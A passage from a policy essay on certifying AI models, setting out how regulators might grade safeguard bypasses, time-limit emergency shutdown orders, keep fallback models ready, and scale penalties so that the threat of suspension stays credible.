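The scale would help a certifier distinguish a fault that can wait for an update from one that justifies immediate suspension. However, the companies writing it are the ones that would face suspension. It also treats a bypass as less serious if attackers can already get the capability elsewhere, so if one developer releases a dangerous capability without good safeguards, similar bypasses of every other model get a lower rating. A certifier could avoid this by also setting an absolute limit for the worst dangers, such as help with biological weapons.

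De Mooy (2026), in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, points out that publishing criteria need not reveal secret tests. American export rules have long publicly stated which encryption strengths they cover, while the government kept its assessment methods classified.

The Atlantic Council article proposes letting the Commerce Department restrict a model only on a written finding by the government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which tests frontier models. For an emergency order, the government would have to document broad, ongoing harm and inform congressional committees within 48 hours. The order would expire after 30 days unless new evidence justified renewing it. The 30-day limit would not have shortened the June shutdown, which lasted 19 days. For the gravest risks, documented and imminent danger would be a better test, because requiring ongoing harm would make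 the government wait until somebody had already used the model to do damage.

The article also warns that companies may stop sharing their findings if disclosure can lead to a shutdown. The June order, which followed a report by a business partner's researchers, gives them some reason to hesitate. A certifier could reduce this risk by being lenient with companies that disclose promptly and withdrawing certificates only for dangerous faults that the operator hides or cannot fix.

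### Dependent users and a credible threat

Anthropic's other models stayed available in June, so many customers could switch to a weaker one. When the filter blocks a request to Fable 5, the service now automatically sends it to a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, and notifies the user. A hospital or power company that has built its software around one model may not be able to switch within 90 minutes. Operators should keep an earlier certified version ready and practice switching to it, although that version may have the same fault that led to the suspension.

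Not every failed certificate requires a shutdown. A certifier and a regulator could agree on responses such as these in advance:

| Finding | Certificate | Service |
|---|---|---|
| Someone has stolen the key that signs log entries | Withdrawn from the date of the theft | Continues with a new key, and investigators treat recent logs as unverified |
| A filter misses more requests than allowed | Suspended | Returns to the last approved filter |
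| Someone has secretly changed a feed's ranking | Suspended | Returns to the last approved ranking, and the operator publishes the change |
| A general bypass gives access to help with biological weapons | Withdrawn | Stops offering the affected capability immediately |

Milder responses also make the threat of a penalty more believable. A certifier will hesitate to withdraw a certificate if that would shut down a service with hundreds of millions of users, and the operator knows it. An operator is more likely to fix a small fault if it expects a small but certain penalty. Gujarat's regulator, by contrast, saved its harshest penalties for the worst polluters.

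For a serious fault, a shutdown is a much stronger threat than a fine. A developer with $500 million in yearly revenue would lose about $26 million if all its sales stopped for 19 days, while the maximum fine for a first violation in Illinois is $1 million. Even a 5% chance of such a shutdown would cost the developer more on average than the certainty of that fine. In June the American government showed that it will use this power against a leading developer, but not that it will do so consistently. A company that cannot tell what leads to a shutdown may put more effort into good relations with officials than into better controls.

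An international certifier would have much less power. It could withdraw a certificate from an American model, but only a government with authority over the company, such as the United States, could make the company stop offering the model. The certifier also could not keep a sound model available. The June order was aimed at foreign nationals, so a foreign government that relied on a certified American service could lose access within hours even if every component still met the standard.
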